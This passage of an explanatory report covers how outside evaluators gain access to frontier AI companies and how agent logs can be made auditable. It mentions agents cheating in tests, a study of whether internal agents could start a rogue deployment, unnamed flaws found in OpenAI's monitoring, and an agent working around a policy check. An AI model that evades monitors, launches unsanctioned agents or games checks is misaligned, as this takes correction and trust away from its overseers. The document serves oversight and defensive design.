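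The outsider should preserve copies before contacting the other party, because a warning gives it time to change its system or delete records. The copies should include the original files, the dates and the settings, and a third party should hold a duplicate so that nobody can later accuse the outsider of editing them. Shambaugh published the agent's activity data for others to download and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account. To protect private information, the public version may have to leave out details that the stored copy keeps.

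For the double refund, the journalist might write: "The buyer's bank statement shows two credits of $80 from the shop. She says she returned only a kettle. We examined this one case after she contacted us, so we don't know how often it happens. We have not seen the shop's payment log or the agent's transcript. We asked the shop for both on 3 April, and it declined, citing customer privacy." The shop can still reply that the second payment was for a toaster. But the buyer has agreed to have her records examined, so the shop has little reason to withhold the order.

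## How much access have AI companies given outside evaluators, and on what terms?

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early procedures as "informal" and saying it wanted formal arrangements, which it did not yet have. By October 2026, six METR staff had office space and company computers at Anthropic.

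Evaluators can now see far more than they could three years ago. But developers mostly grant access voluntarily, and the terms differ so much that two evaluators with "deep access" may be able to support quite different conclusions.

### From prompts to gradients

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its output, which sometimes includes the raw chain of thought. With grey-box access, they also get some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token, and can train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning). With white-box access, they can inspect and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text,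 and can use its gradients, which indicate how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

Suppose the refund agent has a one in a thousand chance of producing "resend" as its next token after a timeout. An evaluator with black-box access would have to repeat the prompt about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability after a single query. Reading token probabilities works less well for behaviour that develops over dozens of steps, because no single token reveals it.

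Deeper access also helps evaluators find abilities that a model doesn't display when asked. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators who altered a model's internals found dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. Some problems can be solved without deeper access, though. UK AISI could not tell whether model B4 could do the cybersecurity tasks it refused. It might have found out with black-box access alone by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

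Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access, which combine access to the model with information about its training data, deployment settings and safeguards, and about the developer's own tests.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Give basic assurance and find some vulnerabilities | Minor updates and low-risk models |
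| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Run more targeted tests and estimate abilities better | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Probably make the most accurate risk assessments | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The information a developer shares with evaluators matters as much as the access it gives them to the model. At the minimal level of disclosure, a developer might only confirm that its own results don't conflict with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the comprehensive level, it would share its full reports and some transcripts so the evaluator could check that claim.

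Evaluators also need time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed in three weeks or less. Four days of white-box access may therefore be less useful than a month of black-box access.

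### What a model can't show

An evaluator with white-box access to the refund agent's model would still need records of the agent's work to find out whether it paid a buyer twice in March. Developers also use their most capable models internally, sometimes long before customers get them, and querying those models afterwards doesn't let an evaluator reconstruct what agents running on them did.

Other questions require different access. To find out whether training rewarded an agent for cheating, an evaluator needs the training data and the code that scored the agent's attempts. Finding out whether a company's monitoring would have caught the cheating requires testing the monitoring system. Staff can explain how people use these systems in practice and mention incidents that nobody wrote up. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so their categories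 of information don't include transcripts of everyday internal use.

Customer data is particularly hard to share. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use Claude through a privacy-preserving system. Each team chose its own questions, and Anthropic released the aggregate data. Aggregate data suits questions about broad patterns much better than questions about one agent's conduct, where the answer may depend on a single line in a transcript.

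*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine whole companies because evidence about one component can mislead. For example, a developer might have a well-behaved model but poor security around it. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

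Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper. All three organizations evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper's claim that no auditor can yet rule out deception doesn't help them sell audits. The claim also fits the Hugging Face investigation, where investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts.

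### Four sets of terms

METR has worked under very different terms in 2026, even with the same company. It does not accept compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens to run them.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment to METR | Right to publish | Company's right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
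| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Queries to the model, its raw chain of thought, and written answers from OpenAI | Ended by 26 June 2026 | None | Only with OpenAI's approval | Covered by its right of approval |
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers | Their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information | Covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 | None | No approval needed for the final report | Any non-public information about the company |
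| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | None | A broad summary only | Sensitive information, and METR could not independently disclose redactions |
| Team inside Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Announced 15 October 2026, with no end date given | None | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |

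The terms didn't improve steadily. METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May without needing the companies' approval, but in June it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about Sol. A right to approve is much stronger than a right to redact, because it lets a company block an entire conclusion. METR still published its finding about Sol's cheating, so OpenAI did not use its right to block that finding.

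### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

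Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. Outsiders could not have reached the same conclusion by testing public models, because the opportunity for a rogue deployment depends on each company's internal safeguards.

The report also drew on METR's collection of 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, from companies' private reports, and from agents cheating in METR's own tests. Companies may have missed or withheld incidents, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is, and it would make companies that disclose more look worse.

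METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information of theirs METR could disclose, and METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments but did not ask for approval.

Before approving the use of its information, a company could withdraw without its participation being made public. If five developers had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had withdrawn after reading its private report, the public report would have covered only the other four and given a more reassuring picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have kept readers from finding out.

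METR says it allowed companies in its pilot to remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and noted this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to those conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

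Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which company had the weakest monitoring. Avoiding comparisons may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR says they found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". A METR researcher had already spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and reported similar findings in March.

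The two researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private, because they could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent avoid detection. That reason doesn't justify the rule that stopped METR and Redwood from independently disclosing redactions, since telling readers that OpenAI removed two paragraphs about a certain topic wouldn't help anyone get past a monitor. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

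The summary is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses up to 21 July, when the period under review ended. The public record doesn't show whether those weaknesses still exist. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A short return visit could have established whether the weaknesses they had found were fixed.

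### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

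Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement at more length. Except in the excluded categories, Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

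METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic depended more on what the company chose to give it. For METR's review of a 2025 report on sabotage risks, Anthropic supplied internal documents, including the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, along with written answers and interviews with key employees. This was generous, but an evaluator who can search the company's systems may also find things that employees didn't think to mention or preferred not to.

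The ban on architectural details could still hinder evaluators, because a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, and therefore how well anyone can monitor it. CNA cites a person familiar with earlier negotiations who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Only METR has this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access. A statement that "outside evaluators reviewed the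 model" therefore means little without the tier.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have become more flexible during the talks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

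### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that it would run pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It links the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find unwanted behaviour during training. This seems closer to research support than to an audit, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and separately assess whether OpenAI's systems can recognise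 such behaviour.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

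OpenAI has given Apollo more access than most evaluators have had, but with restrictions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence appears with them.

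The promise about unfavourable information is welcome but will be hard to enforce. Almost any record from a training run contains intellectual property, so OpenAI could give a valid reason for withholding a record that is also embarrassing. An outsider who hasn't seen the record can't tell whether OpenAI withheld it to protect intellectual property or to avoid embarrassment.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. If another employee approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reposts an NPR report. This could discourage employees from raising concerns about the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.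 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) It also quotes OpenAI's admission that METR's work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

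Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that the assessors are credible and the investigations valuable, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. This seems right, since an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. The programme may still produce useful findings, particularly about model training, which most outside evaluators have never been able to examine.

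### Who pays, and who can end the visit?

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, but it still needs them to grant access. It acknowledges that this dependence affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

METR's conduct is some evidence that this pressure has limits. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This suggests that Anthropic did not want only praise, but its tolerance of one critical review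 doesn't show how it would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey. METR saw some of that evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

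Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. This arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators of advanced models, which include financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate. Faculty may still do competent work, and its staff may have no contact with the people who sell Claude.

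Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that staff observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. OpenAI's November rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods but don't change who chooses the assessors.

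An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The first, principal, is who controls the auditor. The second, substrate, is whether the auditor and the audited agent share components, such as the same family of AI model. The third, evidence, is whether the audited company could have altered the records without anyone noticing. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

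The substrate question matters because evaluators now use AI models to read most transcripts. If an agent and an AI auditor each miss a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1, the auditor catches nothing that the agent missed. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps very little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten such auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

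This gives a clearer reason to worry about using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack. But even reviewers that share no components with the agent may struggle with the same difficult cases.

Logs that the developer controls get a grade of 1 for evidence, however many of them the auditor can read. METR's work at Anthropic would therefore get an overall grade of at most 1 if its conclusions rested on Anthropic's own logs. A two-day visit to read a few selected transcripts could get the same grade. The score is a useful warning that nobody has ruled out tampering, but it is a poor measure of how much an evaluator learned. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat depth of access and coverage of the records as separate questions for this reason.

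They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, using a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This is a modelled estimate, not a measured success rate. It assumes that 90% of the AI auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and that the internal team has a 0.6 probability of reporting a fault.

### Leaks, volume and scope

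Companies worry that evaluators who work in their offices could take secrets to rivals. The concern is reasonable, particularly because METR works with several competing developers. Even an honest evaluator might carry over a general sense of which methods work. Charnock and colleagues also point out that log-probabilities from grey-box access can help reveal a model's size and architecture.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a small group within METR can see. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers can further reduce the risk of a leak by keeping all records and devices on their premises, as OpenAI did in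 July, and by giving evaluators temporary accounts that record which files they open.

These precautions address the risk of leaks by controlling what information leaves the building, without limiting what an evaluator can examine. That risk is a much weaker reason to let a company choose which employees an evaluator can meet, because the same confidentiality rules can cover those conversations.

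Another objection is that the teams are too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He adds that six people with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of documents to read, and he expects most of their findings to come from the areas they have time to examine.

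Six people can't check everything, as Krell says, but whether that matters depends on the claim they are testing. Two researchers showed in three weeks that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses, though even a team ten times larger could not have proved that it had none. Six people can also use a random sample to estimate how often agents break the rules, but they are unlikely to find a rare problem that nobody has told them to look for. Anthropic would strengthen the arrangement by adding evaluators as it uses more agents.

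The objection about scope is the most serious of the three, because neither good security nor a larger team can fix it. A company that chooses the models, dates and staff can keep an evaluator away from a problem without hiding any document within the agreed scope. Some limits are practical, since a team with four months needs a specific question. Apollo's question follows from its own earlier research on scheming, and METR has discretion over what to investigate in its first assessment at OpenAI. But an evaluator that finds signs of a problem in a model outside the agreement needs OpenAI's permission to investigate.

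Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused access to a certain training run, readers can work out which conclusions this affects. They could not do that if a company had silently left METR's spring pilot.

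## What kind of logging would let outsiders check an agent's record?

Most companies log their agents' actions to help engineers find bugs. An engineer usually trusts the software that wrote the log and can ask a colleague about gaps, but an outside evaluator can't rely on either. In the Hugging Face case, for example, Wijk and colleagues had to take OpenAI's word that it had removed nothing from the transcripts.

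An audit trail is a log that someone can check without trusting whoever ran the agent. To turn its log into one, the kettle shop would need to put more detail in each entry, have another party record the most important actions, protect the log against later edits, and let evaluators search it themselves.

### Which events belong in the log?

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record. Interaction records contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. Action records cover calls to tools and services. Delegation records show when one agent gives another a task and some of its permissions. Authorization transition records show when permissions change, for example because a manager approved a larger refund. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

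The log should also include attempts that failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and sends it after a person approves. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

A missing entry can be ambiguous too. If a run's log contains no approval, either nobody approved anything or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that marking the start and end of each phase might help, though they regard this as an open problem. If an approval phase had a start marker but no end marker, an auditor would at least know where to look for lost entries.

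The harness should write part of each entry before it sends a request and the rest when the reply arrives. If it waits for the reply to write anything, a crash during step 6 of the refund run could leave no record that the agent had ordered a payment. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed version of this. Before a request goes out, the system signs a "permit" that contains the decision to allow the request and a hash of its contents. A "closure record" later adds a hash of what the system sent. If the agent had permission to refund $80 but sent an order for $800, the two hashes would differ. The permit's hash covers the body of the request but not directly the address it goes to, so a deployment that needs to check the address has to add another signature.

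### One entry from the refund run

At step 6, the agent ordered a refund and received a timeout. A useful entry for that step might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Later question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run and entry number | Run 2207, entry 14 | Is an entry missing from this run? |
| Versions | Model, harness 3.2, refund tool 1.8 | What would an investigator have to rerun? |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 2 | Which rules applied? |
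| Acting for | The shop's refund desk | Who gave the agent this job? |
| Tool and arguments | Refund; order 5512; $80; the buyer's card | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Authorization | Grant 118: one refund of up to $100 on order 5512 | Did the agent have permission for this payment? |
| Time | Sent 10:14:07, reply 10:14:37 | Did the permission come before the action? |
| Correlation identifier | 5512-b | Which entry in the payment provider's log is about the same request? |
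| Result | "Timeout" | What did the agent know before step 7? |
| Hash of the previous entry | 9f2c… | Has anyone changed an earlier entry? |

The log should record the exact reply, not the harness's interpretation of it. If the harness had logged "timeout" as "failed", an auditor would think the agent had good reason to pay again.

The correlation identifier is easy to overlook because it means nothing by itself. Without it, an auditor who finds two payments of $80 in the provider's log has to use the times and amounts to guess which request caused which payment. The shop can guess fairly safely when it refunds one kettle, but not when it handles 4,000 refunds a month.

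The authorization field should refer to a permission that another system issued. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), says that a user's confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it leads to a grant from the authorization server. A person can still approve a clearly defined batch of refunds at once. Zhao points out that an auditor can check a grant for such a batch just as well as separate approvals, and warns that people who approve actions one at a time may start to approve them automatically.

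Prompts and reasoning are too long for an entry like this, so the shop can store them separately and put a reference and a hash in the entry.

### Evidence the agent can't reach

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a test that collects this kind of evidence while agents work. It has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and online retail. Each task has rules about which tools and records each agent may use and what it may tell other agents. The agents see the goal and their tools but not these rules, and judging starts only after the run ends.

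HarnessAudit numbers every tool call and message and records them in an append-only log. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run. If an agent issues two refunds but reports only one, the saved database will still contain both.

The test also shows why logs should include the arguments of each tool call. HarnessAudit compares protected values, such as an order number, with the ones the task allows, so it can catch an agent that uses the right tool on the wrong customer. A log of tool names alone would not reveal this error.

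Each agent team also gets a score for how well it stayed within its permitted access to records. The score starts at 1 for each task and loses 0.15 for every minor violation and 0.30 for every serious one, with a minimum of 0. Of the seven models tested in the OpenClaw harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on task completion (0.74) but lowest on staying within its permitted access (0.17).

HarnessAudit's evidence is not fully independent of the harness, however. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it takes the tool calls from session files that the harness writes. This protects the audit from an agent's false report but not from a faulty harness. If a harness discarded some calls, as SWE-agent did, they would be missing from the audit too. The saved database would reveal missing calls that changed its data, but not failed attempts or calls that only read records.

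### Where can a second writer sit?

Outsiders could check an agent's record against a second one, kept by a system outside the harness's control. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a second record exposed nearly all the alterations that readers of a single record often missed. They built a sandbox to keep the second record, but a working agent already interacts with several systems that could keep one.

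| Second writer | What it sees | What it misses | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, which passes on the agent's calls | Requests, arguments and replies | Calls that take another route, and what happens after it passes a request on | Three refund orders, a refusal, a timeout and a confirmation |
| Authorization server | Permissions, their limits and who approved them | Whether and how the agent used them | One grant for one refund |
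| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model, and the model's replies | What happened outside the conversation | The agent's decision to resend |
| Receiving service, here the payment provider | Requests that arrived and their effects | Requests that never arrived, and the agent's reasons | Two payments of $80 |

To check the claim that the agent never pays twice, the evaluator needs the payment provider's log, because the gateway's log would show only the timeout. The gateway's log is better for checking the claim that the agent never tries to pay without permission, because some of those attempts may never reach the provider.

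It also matters who owns each system. The shop probably runs its own gateway and authorization server, but the payment provider is a separate company with no obvious reason to protect the shop's agent. The model provider is also separate, unless an AI developer is testing its own agents.

Zhao suggests that besides logging each action, a gateway should also check it against its grant before letting it through. The shop's gateway could then have held the order at step 7 until someone found out whether the previous payment had gone through.

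Intercepting and recording an agent's calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers that intercepts each call, checks it against a policy and signs a record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A gateway that only keeps records would avoid these false alarms, but it wouldn't block any harmful calls. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the whole chain of agents that led to it.

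Records are harder to check when a task passes between agents from different companies. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Someone has to connect the three companies' records to find out whose agent made the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz want every participant to record its own part and pass on a shared identifier and a reference to the previous event.

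Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. If the airline's log is missing, the other two logs may show only that the booking agency passed on the right request, but that is still enough to clear the user's own agent.

### How an outsider can expose a later edit

The log should sit on a system the agent has no permission to change, and resetting the agent's workspace shouldn't delete it. The message board in the Hugging Face case met neither requirement.

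The shop's own staff could still change the log. A hash chain alone won't expose the change, because someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash. Checkpoints held by an outside party can expose it. Suppose the shop sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour, and that party records it with the time. The refund agent's timeout is in the log by 10:15. If an employee changes it to "declined" at 11:20 and rebuilds the chain, the new chain won't match the hash the outside party received at 11:00. If the employee makes the change at 10:40, the 11:00 checkpoint will match the altered log and won't reveal the edit.

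More frequent checkpoints leave less time to edit the log undetected. But they can't show that the harness left out an entry, so the shop also needs a second writer.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose storing these deposits in a transparency log, a public or shared register that only allows additions and issues a receipt for each record. Everyone who can read the log sees the same history, so the shop couldn't show one version to a regulator and another to the buyer. For more protection, a company can register its records with several such logs and compare them.

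They also discuss attestation, in which a computer provides evidence of what software it was running when it wrote a record. Attestation could show that the shop used an unmodified copy of harness 3.2. But an unmodified copy of SWE-agent would still have lost some of the model's calls. Attestation therefore helps rule out tampering, but it doesn't show that the software records everything.

Who holds the signing key also matters. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An entry signed by the harness reaches the top level, but the signature shows only that someone with the harness's key signed it. An agent that can use that key can also sign false entries.

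The log has to last at least as long as problems take to appear. A buyer may notice a duplicate payment within a month, while a pattern of unfair refusals might take years to emerge. Laws set some minimum periods, but a sensible design would keep amounts, times, identifiers and hashes longer than full conversations, and stop all deletion as soon as someone reports an incident. If the shop deletes a conversation and keeps its hash, an auditor can use the hash to recognise a genuine copy from elsewhere but can't reconstruct the text from it.

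### What should an evaluator be able to ask?

Evaluators need to be able to query the log through an interface (an API) that the company can't quietly adjust for each request, rather than rely on an export, which is a file of records that the company hands over.

Suppose an evaluator wants a count of the shop's runs in March and the transcripts of 200 runs drawn at random. At the end of each day, the shop should have deposited a list of run identifiers and a hash of each transcript with an outside party. The evaluator should draw the sample only after these deposits, because if the shop knew which runs had been chosen, it could edit those transcripts before depositing their hashes.

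Next, the evaluator writes a search rule, such as "more than one refund request on the same order". The interface should return the matching transcripts, the number of matches, and the exact rule it applied. If the shop removes a value, the field should remain, with a note of who removed the value and why. An evaluator who sees "recipient removed: customer privacy" then knows that claims that depend on the recipient can't be checked.

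The last request is to rerun a case, which requires a snapshot of the starting conditions. Supporting this takes the most resources, so an organization might save full snapshots only for a random sample of runs and for any run that triggers an alarm.

Judging an old run again takes fewer resources than running the agent again. HarnessAudit keeps its traces and final databases, so another evaluator can apply different rules to them. This can reveal violations that the original rules missed, but not what the agent would have done under other conditions.

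Kühlewind and Birkholz list a query interface for auditors among possible future standards. It would let auditors search records by session, workflow, agent, tool, time range or the person the agent was acting for, and would include privacy controls. That would cover much of the searching, but they don't mention counts, random draws or reruns.

### What exists so far?

A customer who receives every session through Anthropic's compliance export can already count the sessions and draw a random sample. An outside evaluator needs the customer's cooperation to do the same, and both depend on Anthropic's software having recorded everything.

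Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations, also saves a log of each test. Evaluators can run it themselves, so trust is less of a problem, but its logs cover tests and not an agent's work for customers. OpenTelemetry's conventions can describe that work, but they make the text of messages optional, so two companies can both follow them and have very different records.

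The draft by Kasselman and colleagues goes further by setting a minimum. Every audit event must record:

- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action it requested and whether it got permission
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission or corrective step, and the reason.

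The records must be tamper-evident, but each company decides how long to keep them.

The required fields don't include the amount of a refund or the payment tool's reply. Zhao wants them to include the arguments passed to a tool, such as the refund amount, and notes that guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, already asks for arguments.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft and replaced it in September 2026 with AIMS, the draft that Zhao examined. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. The proposals by Kühlewind and Birkholz and by Munoz are individual drafts, which the IETF has not endorsed. The reference implementation of the Munoz draft is software from Munoz's employer, and it doesn't yet fill in the field for the person an agent acts for.

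Two other drafts define formats for the record itself. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) describes signed records of whole sessions, including messages, tool calls and reasoning, in a common format for agents from different vendors. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail* requires fields for an agent's identity, actions and outcomes, links entries by hash, and makes signatures optional. HarnessAudit needed a separate converter for each harness, so a common format would save evaluators a lot of work. But it wouldn't make it any harder for a harness to leave an action out of the record.

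The international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao could not read either text, so it is unclear whether they call for a second writer. In July, the American institute NIST published a draft, AI 300-1, with templates for documenting datasets and models. The draft leaves documentation of whole systems to future work, so it has no set field for a step like the shop's approval.

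Without waiting for these standards, a company can use the "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose. Its six questions cover which actions and phases a system records, which policies an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the log, and what happens if the log is missing. From the last answer, a buyer could learn before an incident that Aegis has no built-in way to recover from a missing log and depends on outside evidence.

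### What does a detailed log give away?

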